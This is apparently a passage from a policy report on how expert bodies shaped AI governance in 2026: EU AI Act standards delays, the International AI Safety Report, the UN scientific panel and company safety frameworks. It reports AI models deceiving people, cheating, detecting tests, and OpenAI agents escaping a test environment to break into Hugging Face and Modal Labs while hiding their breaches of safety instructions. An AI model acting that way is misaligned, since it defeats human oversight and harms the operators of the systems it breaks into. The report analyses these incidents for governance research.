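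Another complaint concerned the environment. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports an inquiry into possible gaps between the Act and the code, including on energy use. In October 2026 the Ombudsman closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) suggests she thought the Commission had more to do. If a code omits part of what legislators wanted, signatories may neglect that part because they expect officials to judge them by the code.

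### How late standards helped to postpone the law

JTC 21 has so far affected the AI Act most through its delays. The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the committee missed both dates. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies complained that they would have to comply without knowing what regulators would accept.

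In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts before showing them to the working groups for final comments. The boards wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, which would still have been months after the duties began.

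On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. This would have made the committee's progress a formal condition for starting the duties early.

Legislators kept the final dates but made them fixed. Parliament adopted the change on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and member governments approved it on 29 June. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it took effect, six days before the original deadline. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, now begin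 on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The missing standards were one of several causes. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) also mentions delays in appointing national authorities to enforce the Act. The package was part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law, in which the Commission put forward ten such packages from February 2025. Some legislators might have wanted a postponement even if every standard had been ready.

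The rules for general-purpose models faced the same campaign for simplification and heavy lobbying, but they took effect on time, three weeks after their code of practice appeared. The comparison is imperfect because these rules apply to far fewer companies. Still, it supports the view that the lack of standards made the high-risk duties easier to postpone, because it gave legislators a reason that even supporters of the Act could accept.

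Nobody has shown that JTC 21 wanted this result. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies were slowing the work to keep it at the international level, where they have more influence. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work by a year, but the experts who resisted that standard to protect the Act's purpose also prolonged the dispute. A committee that works by consensus can delay a law simply because its members disagree.

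*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the extra time only delays the problem. If JTC 21 misses its next target too, legislators will have to either postpone again or enforce duties without a full set of standards.

### Are private committees making law?

Critics object that legislators have handed decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations where large companies have the most people, money and experience. Researchers cited by Corporate Europe Observatory say the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show that AI systems respect fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi, who represents European trade unions in standard-setting, accepts that technical committees are useful for technical details but does not think they should make decisions about rights.

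Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about who sits on JTC 21. The Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, which together made up 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which academics, public authorities, civil society and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

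Neither count is reliable. The LinkedIn search missed members who do not advertise their role, and the survey depended on who answered and how they described themselves. A self-employed consultant could appear as industry in one and as independent in the other. Corporations alone account for 38 percent of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found, so whether industry has a majority depends on whether consultants count as industry. But the Commission told the group in January 2025 that industry still made up most of the participants.

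Votes and staff time may matter more than seats. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. National delegations do, and a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. An unnamed expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. Two of the 89 members of the British committee on AI came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegates must present the position their national body has agreed.

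Defenders of the system reply that standards need people who know how to build and test AI, many of whom work in industry. Legislators could not realistically specify test procedures for every kind of high-risk system, or update them as the technology changed. Smaller interests also have some influence. A small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The European Commission (2025) added, in its reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, that many more fundamental rights experts took part in this work than in developing standards for other product safety laws.

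Their main reply is that public authorities have the last word. The Commission used that power when it refused ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that large companies wanted. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their detail, their scope and how well they fit together.

The Commission can reject a standard much more easily than it can replace one. The Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. When the standards did not arrive, legislators changed the date of the law. They can overrule the committee, but they depend on it until they have a text of their own.

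The critics are therefore right that JTC 21 exercises some public power, though companies do not simply control it. Their case is strongest on secrecy. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part or who they work for, and its minutes are not public. Reading the drafts can also be expensive, since JTC 21 has several dozen projects and the German standards body DIN (2026) charges at least €149.80 for the draft quality management standard alone.

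Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, asking for the openness that the Commission requires of its own expert groups. The Commission answered that it had no record of the experts' employers, and that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would not slow the drafting much, and it would let outsiders check whether agreement among seven countries was the view of one company.

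## Do international scientific reports change what governments put on the agenda?

Technical standards can gain legal force through laws that specify what companies get by following them. The International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's scientific panel have no comparable status, so they can change policy only if officials read or hear about them and decide to act. In 2026 the two processes published a total of four documents, and governments spent far more time on the dangers of advanced AI than they had a year earlier. But in the same months, AI agents broke into real computer systems and company leaders asked for international rules. Either development could have drawn much of that attention without any panel.

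### How the safety report is made

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there wanted a shared account of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Britain also supplies the staff, and the UK government (2025) promised to keep doing so until the report had a suitable international home. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the secretariat was still in Britain's AI Security Institute a year later.

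Under the rules the UK government published in February 2024, the Chair sets the scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, and makes the final decisions about the text. The advisory panel of government nominees meets at least twice to comment on drafts and then sees a near-final version, but it cannot block anything. Governments have much less control over this report than over the climate panel's summaries, which helps explain how a new edition could appear after about a year.

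According to a list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the advisers are also to share and promote the findings in their own countries after publication. Some already advise their governments. Canada's nominee, for instance, was Mona Nemer, its chief science adviser. Haas would recognise this as a way for expert ideas to enter a government. It also means that praise from an adviser's own government is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

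### The editions and the summits

Most editions came out shortly before an international AI summit, where governments could have used them.

| Published | Edition | Next summit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul, May 2024 |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris, February 2025 |
| October 2025 | Interim update | Delhi, February 2026 |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Delhi, February 2026 |

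The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the future of general-purpose AI remarkably uncertain, and its contributors said they still disagreed on major questions. Some thought the worst risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years.

A year later Bengio was firmer, saying in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year, but that researchers now had early evidence of models deceiving people, cheating and detecting when they were being tested. The 220-page second report warned that AI's progress in science had increased the threat of new biological weapons, and that testing before release was getting harder because models increasingly detected the tests. The team had added the October update because it thought a single annual report could not keep up with the field.

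The summits moved away from safety. France and India dropped the word from the titles of their meetings, calling them the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. The Paris declaration concentrated on open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign it. Britain, which had commissioned the safety report, complained that the text dealt too little with national security. The voluntary declaration in Delhi centred on wider access to AI and its social and economic benefits. Bengio had told Transformer beforehand that he did not expect a treaty, though he thought such meetings helped governments coordinate informally.

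Host governments seem more likely to have chosen summit themes that suited them than to have followed the reports. France wanted investment and India wanted access to the technology, and neither aim depended on how likely a model was to deceive its testers. If the reports had set the agenda, the summits would probably have focused more on danger as the findings grew more worrying. The reports may have kept safety from dropping off the agenda altogether, but nothing in the public record shows this.

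The report also lost its most important supporter, the United States. Bengio confirmed that it had supported the first full edition but declined to support the second. China, Britain and the EU continued to support it. The UK government had described an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, and Bengio and colleagues counted 29 for the 2026 edition. The science had not weakened in the meantime. The simplest explanation is the election of a new American president, as it is for the change in American speeches between the Bletchley and Paris summits.

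### How the UN panel came about

The UN's panel has a separate origin. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a temporary group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among all governments. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), governments included both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, that month. Resolution 79/325 established them in August 2025.

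The advisory body probably influenced governments, since they created both of the institutions it proposed, but the dates leave some doubt. Governments could hardly have read the final report, debated it and written its proposals into the Compact within a few weeks, so the ideas must have reached the negotiators earlier. Some negotiators may also have thought of a scientific panel independently, since the climate panel was an obvious model.

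The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members first met on 3 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and published their preliminary report on 1 July.

### The preliminary report

The central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI organised its findings into seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. These cover much more than the safety report, which concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems. The panel is not allowed to cover military uses in the preliminary report or in its later work.

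According to Fudan University's summary, the panel found that companies and governments cannot measure AI systems as fast as the systems improve, partly because models may have memorised the test questions. It reported that very few companies can train the leading models and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's top computing clusters. It also found that current models cover only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, which matters when a clinic or a school depends on the models. The panel argued that rules written for chatbots are a poor fit for agents, which are AI systems that can use software and carry out tasks with little supervision.

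The members had only four months and acknowledged gaps in what they knew, including AI's effect on productivity and jobs, the risk of chemical and biological misuse, and whether the available tools for governing AI work in practice. Because of the last gap, the report gives a finance or technology minister a reason to act but little evidence about which action would help.

Guterres used the launch to press governments to act. He told them "Do not wait" and added that nobody could any longer claim not to have known, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel may not prescribe policy, so it suited both sides for Guterres to call for action. But he had set up the body that proposed the panel, and his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the panel's secretariat. His support therefore shows only that the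 UN's leadership wanted to use the report.

The Fudan paper was also enthusiastic about the report, praising it for moving the debate from competing opinions to shared evidence. It mentioned the panel's two Chinese members and its recognition of China's openly released models. It also noted that the panel's listed donors were three rich countries (Germany, Japan and Spain) and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network.

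### The Geneva dialogue

Governments discussed the panel's report on 6 and 7 July in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1* reports that it reached participants only days before the meeting. Most delegations must have decided what they wanted to say before they saw the findings.

The meeting was not meant to produce an agreement. According to a UN transcript of the planning, member states and other participants would jointly chair discussions, panel members might open them with short talks, and the dialogue's co-chairs would write a summary. IISD (2026) reports that Guterres proposed four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. A government could agree with all four without committing to any of them, because a co-chairs' summary is not binding.

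The clearest change was in who took part. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before joined a discussion on AI. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries were outside every major AI governance initiative and that only seven, all rich, belonged to every one. If Guterres was using a similar test, most of the excluded countries had now taken part in at least one initiative. Clark and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include a change in participation. But the dialogue's open format brought these countries in, and they would have come whatever the scientists had written.

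The figure of 118 also shows how easily people can overestimate a report's influence. In a UN transcript, a speaker arguing for wider participation attributes the figure to the panel's "preliminary scientific assessment". A word search would correctly count this as a citation of the panel, but UN officials had been using the number since 2024, so the speaker could have made the same argument without the panel.

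### Two reports, one scientist

The UN panel and the safety report agree on a great deal. Both warn that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to manage it, and both describe evidence of deceptive behaviour. The UN panel's "evidence challenge" is essentially the safety report's evidence dilemma.

Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, so a minister should not treat their agreement as two separate findings. Both groups also read much the same research, a good deal of which comes from the companies. If that research has a common flaw, both reports will probably repeat it.

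The UN panel still adds something, because its other 39 members were chosen through a different process and each could have refused to sign. They, more than Bengio, are probably the reason it pays attention to languages, farming and unequal access, since the safety report covers these subjects much less. But governments that want independent confirmation would need a group with different leaders to review the evidence on loss of control without starting from either report.

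Bengio's position also has an advantage, because he can personally recommend policies even though neither process may. In September he asked the UN Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and international agreements on making AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Grundmann thought that the climate panel had quietened scientists who might have campaigned for action. That has plainly not happened here, although a government that dislikes Bengio's proposals now has a reason to doubt the reports as well.

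### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN panel assessed the incident in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes two lessons. The more ordinary one is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities. The more worrying one is that agents may pick up their own goals from the way companies now train them, then deliberately break safety instructions and hide it. If so, better security will not be enough, because a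 capable agent may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long named for it had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said this uncertainty was not a sign that the systems will stay controllable. That seems right, since one contained incident is little evidence of what a more capable agent could do.

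The panel published the brief as an advance unedited version within months of the incident, sooner than the annual reports could have covered it. The UN had no right to review or approve the brief. It also gave delegates an account that did not come from OpenAI or Hugging Face, which both had reputations to protect. It is harder to say whether the brief influenced any government, because so much else happened that week.

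### What governments did in the autumn

- On 21 September, the same day as the brief, Norway and Finland published an appeal for international control of frontier models. It asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and a study of whether to create an international institution. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission as the first signatories.
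- On 23 September France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.
- On 9 November governments and companies met in Paris and promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*.
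- On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

Support for the Nordic appeal grew to 32 states by late November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Norway also made frontier AI safety its main priority for chairing Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

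The two countries that matter most disagreed about how to govern AI. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls at the Council meeting, while China called for shared global governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international talks must not "drift toward global governance".

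### Getting the subject discussed

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI that week, up from three in 2017. The two counts presumably cover different sets of speeches, but both show a large increase.

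Much of the increase has an obvious cause unrelated to either panel. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the debate in which only five delegations mentioned AI. A count for each year since then would be more useful because it could show whether the number of delegations mentioning AI jumped after ChatGPT, after the first safety report, or only in 2026.

The tone of the discussion is a better test. The consultancy Access Partnership wrote of the 2025 Assembly that AI was everywhere "but urgency was not". The first full safety report had been available for eight months by then, and every participating government had an adviser who was supposed to promote it. A year later the Assembly seemed much more worried. The evidence in the reports had become stronger, but AI agents had also broken into real systems, and the heads of leading companies had warned that they might not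 be able to control what they were building.

When governments explain why they put AI risk on the agenda, they point to the events and the companies. The Nordic appeal cites AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as well as warnings from "leading scientists and executives". It names neither the safety report nor the UN panel. The brief cannot have prompted the appeal, because 20 governments could not have negotiated and signed it on the day the brief appeared. The scientists mentioned in the appeal may well include Bengio and his colleagues, in which case the reports would deserve some indirect credit.

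At Bridgetown, Guterres again spoke of developers sounding the alarm, and of outages and cyberattacks. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) likewise presented company leaders' warnings as the reason for urgent legal work. Politicians find such warnings hard to ignore because an executive who asks for limits on the company's own product seems to be arguing against self-interest. Still, it is a little odd that warnings from people with billions of dollars at stake carry more weight than a scientific panel's.

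Australia shows how hard it can be to isolate a report's effect. Its industry department published a summary of the 2026 safety report, and a researcher at its national science agency sat on the advisory panel. The report may have influenced Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's decision to sign the Nordic appeal. But two days after signing, he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If the government already knew about this when he signed, the report was probably not the main reason.

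The reports may have affected how officials understood the incidents more than whether they discussed them. Haas expected experts to have most influence after a crisis, when leaders need someone to explain what went wrong. The September brief explained the break-in as evidence about how companies train agents, when officials could easily have treated it as one more hack. The Center on International Cooperation relied on the brief for its account of the incident, so at least some people who follow the UN closely were using it. Only ministers or their staff could confirm that the brief changed a government's view, and none has said so publicly.

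### Creating more bodies

Expert bodies on AI have been most successful at getting governments to create further bodies. The Bletchley summit led to the safety report, and the UN's advisory body led to a panel and a dialogue. The Nordic appeal raised the possibility of an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. Guterres has also proposed a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity.

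This effect is real, and the advisory body's part in it is among the better documented cases of expert influence on AI. It also fits the sceptics' view, because a government that supports a new panel gives up little and has no duty to act on the panel's findings. Even in the United States, which opposed the UN panel, the White House launched an AI task force in October. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* describes its purpose as American leadership in identifying new threats and safety risks.

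More international bodies may eventually lead to action if they give officials a place to work out the details. The Vienna Convention did this for ozone. It required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. However, the ozone negotiators were working towards limits on a few known chemicals, whereas governments discussing AI have not yet agreed what they would limit.

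### Producing commitments

Commitments are scarcer, and most are voluntary. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. allAfrica doesn't report any country adopting that condition. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China, which may be the autumn's most important agreement because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. The United States made the deal after rejecting the UN panel and withdrawing its support from the safety report, so the reports probably didn't cause it.

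Guterres's proposed framework would cover safety measures, testing, transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Gill stressed that countries could use it to build their own systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. The Bridgetown meeting had no negotiated outcome, and its final text was mainly a call for governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the global South.

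The panel's second brief, published the day before that summit, is more likely to have shaped what Guterres said there. It made no recommendations, but it pointed out the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, where models often perform worse and can be less safe. Guterres cited it and said the summit could help every country test whether AI works safely in local conditions. But he had been calling for more capacity since at least July, so the brief probably gave him a good example for a policy he already wanted.

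One proposal, better reporting of AI incidents, does appear almost everywhere. Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both asked the Security Council for it. The Nordic leaders wanted it, the Paris signatories promised to share warnings, and Guterres asked for openness about near misses too. The UN panel's preliminary report had also listed incident reporting among the things the world would need. This looks like the third step on the scale of evidence, the adoption of an expert proposal, but the common source is far from clear because governments could have found the idea in many places. California had required incident reports since January, a state bill vetoed in 2024 would have required them earlier, and the panel itself pointed to examples in aviation and medicine.

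Reporting would also help some countries much more than others. Gill cited World Bank figures that put the number of computer incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. A government without such a team could receive a prompt warning and have nobody to act on it.

US policy in 2026 is the strongest evidence against the reports' influence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes how US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. No other government did anything as drastic to a leading developer that year. The UN panel had not yet published anything, and the administration had already declined to support the safety report. Domestic pressure continued with an open letter from AI company employees in July and a White House accord with companies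 in September. American policy therefore became more interventionist without any visible help from the international reports.

The reports can still be useful to countries other than the United States, which has its own agencies, researchers and access to the companies. Barbados, Kenya and Moldova cannot inspect a frontier model, and the reports may be their only account of the risks that doesn't come from a foreign company or government. If the reports change any government's priorities, it will probably be in a country like these. The effect on the most powerful developers would then depend on whether many smaller countries can act together, for example by making Macron's condition a requirement for access to their markets.

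### What the May 2027 session could show

The panel's first comprehensive report should appear in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel will have had about a year to prepare it, compared with four months for the preliminary version. Governments should also have more time to read it if the panel publishes it further ahead of the meeting than it published the preliminary version before Geneva.

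They will meet under a new Secretary-General, because Guterres, who regularly cited the panel's findings in his speeches, leaves office at the end of December 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical to the UN's work on AI. If governments still take up the panel's work under a successor who cares less about AI, that would be good evidence that the panel has an influence of its own. If their interest fades, much of the panel's apparent influence in 2026 was probably due to Guterres.

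Speeches that mention the report will be weak evidence that it changed what governments put on the agenda. It would be stronger evidence if governments adopted the panel's definition of loss of control for a reporting system, or began to negotiate the text of the framework that Guterres wants by November. The evidence would be stronger still if a government changed a position it had defended in 2026 and gave one of the panel's findings as its reason. Such a change by India or the United States would be much harder to explain without the report than one by Britain or France, which already take the risks seriously.

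Events in the months before the session may matter as much as the session itself. If there is another serious incident in April, governments will arrive alarmed, and nobody will be able to separate its effect from the report's. A spring without one would allow a better test, because delegates would have little except the panel's evidence to keep AI risk near the top of their agenda. The United Nations expects the panel's work to inform a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact later in 2027, when the General Assembly will also decide whether the panel should continue.

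## Do companies and researchers act on expert agreement when no law requires it?

Companies can follow expert advice without waiting for a government. AI developers employ many of the experts, and some of their chief executives have signed warnings. If expert agreement can change conduct without a law, the effect should be easiest to see at these companies. They have usually responded by publishing plans, and some of their more demanding steps came after accidents.

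### Statements and open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, got more support from the industry that May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Signing committed the companies to little, because the statement did not say who should do what.

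The clearest response came from Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, who quoted the sentence to the European Parliament that September and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the climate panel. The statement's effect in Britain is harder to isolate because the government was already acting on AI. It announced the Bletchley summit eight days after the statement, but it had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement. The statement may still have made it easier to justify a summit on extreme risks.

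Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, have made more specific requests. In October 2023 they asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they called for international emergency plans and for red lines that countries could verify.

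Outsiders can't easily check whether companies have met the spending request, because companies seldom publish how they divide their research budgets. Two months after the Beijing meeting set out its red lines, companies at the Seoul AI summit, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, publicly took a similar step by promising to define risks they would treat as intolerable. But Anthropic had published its own thresholds in 2023, so the idea may not have come from Beijing.

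The red line on self-improvement also leaves companies a lot of room. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Using AI this way may not cross the line, since people can approve it in advance.

The dialogues may have had more influence through the people who attended. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have all taken part and are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

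Employees of AI companies made a later appeal on 28 July 2026, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, so people who opposed an immediate slowdown could also sign.

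The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's friendly reply in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said it believes AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. In that statement, the company gave no date and promised no change to its own research.

OpenAI had already taken a more drastic step, but in response to a security failure. On 21 July it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training. He later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause in training without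 success, and the break-in led to one only at OpenAI.

### Company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best-documented voluntary practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework was to explain how the company would test for severe risks and set the thresholds at which it would consider them intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

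A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks, more than double the number before 2025. Such counts became a poorer measure of voluntary conduct in 2026, because California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish their frameworks.

The dates suggest that companies published their frameworks for different reasons. Anthropic published in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit. These three did not need the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had taken advice from ARC Evals, a small research group that later became METR, so the idea came more from a few specialists than from any broad consensus. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in February 2025, the month of the deadline, although xAI's framework was only a draft. The commitments probably mattered to these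 four, at least for the timing.

The companies were also preparing for a law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin that August, and the EU had been asking for similar frameworks in drafts of its code of practice since November 2024. Expected regulation may explain much of what looks like respect for expert advice, but it does not explain every company's behavior. The French company Mistral had signed at Seoul and was plainly subject to EU law, yet it missed the deadline.

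Competition gives companies a reason to weaken their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It attached conditions, including that it would announce the change publicly, but the exception still weakens the commitment when the competitive pressure to break it is greatest.

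Studies of the frameworks' content have been critical. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best parts of every framework would have reached only 52 percent. The scores are low partly because the study compares a young industry with established ones such as aviation and nuclear power. But the 52 percent figure shows that each company could have scored considerably higher by copying its rivals.

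Whether companies keep their promises is harder to study than what they promise. Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. They scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights. A company might have good security and disclose little about it, so the scores measure only visible compliance. Still, the companies had given the public little reason to believe their promises about security.

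There is some evidence that companies have changed what they do. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* describes tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. These measures cost money and annoy some legitimate users, so they are stronger evidence than another published plan. They reach the fourth step on the scale of evidence.

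It is less clear how much expert agreement contributed to these safeguards. The three companies wrote their frameworks before the Seoul commitments and the first edition of the safety report, and each also had to consider its reputation and legal liability. The safeguards' value is uncertain too. According to the same update, skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time.

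### Research priorities

Researchers might be easier to influence than companies, since a list of open problems can guide their work without costing anyone sales. The Singapore Consensus was an attempt to provide one. In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore, among them staff of leading American and Chinese institutions, and the organisers published the result in May. They divided the field into three areas:

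- Assessing risk, which includes measuring dangerous abilities, auditing models and predicting effects on society.
- Developing trustworthy systems, which includes specifying what a system should do, building it to do that and verifying the result.
- Controlling systems after deployment, which includes monitoring them, stopping them and making society more resilient to failures.

This mostly described work already under way. Its organisers built on the safety report and adopted the same approach of using several layers of defence. They also identified topics on which rival companies and countries would all gain from cooperating, such as ways to verify what an AI system is doing.

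The joint tests of AI models by government institutes are not clearly a result of the Singapore meeting, because the first dates from November 2024, five months before it. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Britain and other countries have taken part, and in July 2025 they published an exercise on AI agents that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's government both hosted the meeting and helped to lead the tests, so the same officials' interests could explain both.

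It is similarly hard to show that the Consensus influenced funding. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million with partners that included Canada's institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The research it pays for falls within the second and third areas of the Consensus. But the announcement came less than three months after the Consensus, which is too little time to assemble an international group of funders in response. More likely, the fund and the Consensus both came from the same small field, whose members already agreed on what it needed.

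A citation in a funding call would add little evidence that the Consensus influences research. It would be stronger evidence if a funder moved money to a neglected topic and said the Consensus was the reason. Without a case like that, the list is better evidence of what safety researchers agree on than of a change in what they do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed at Seoul, did not sign the accord.

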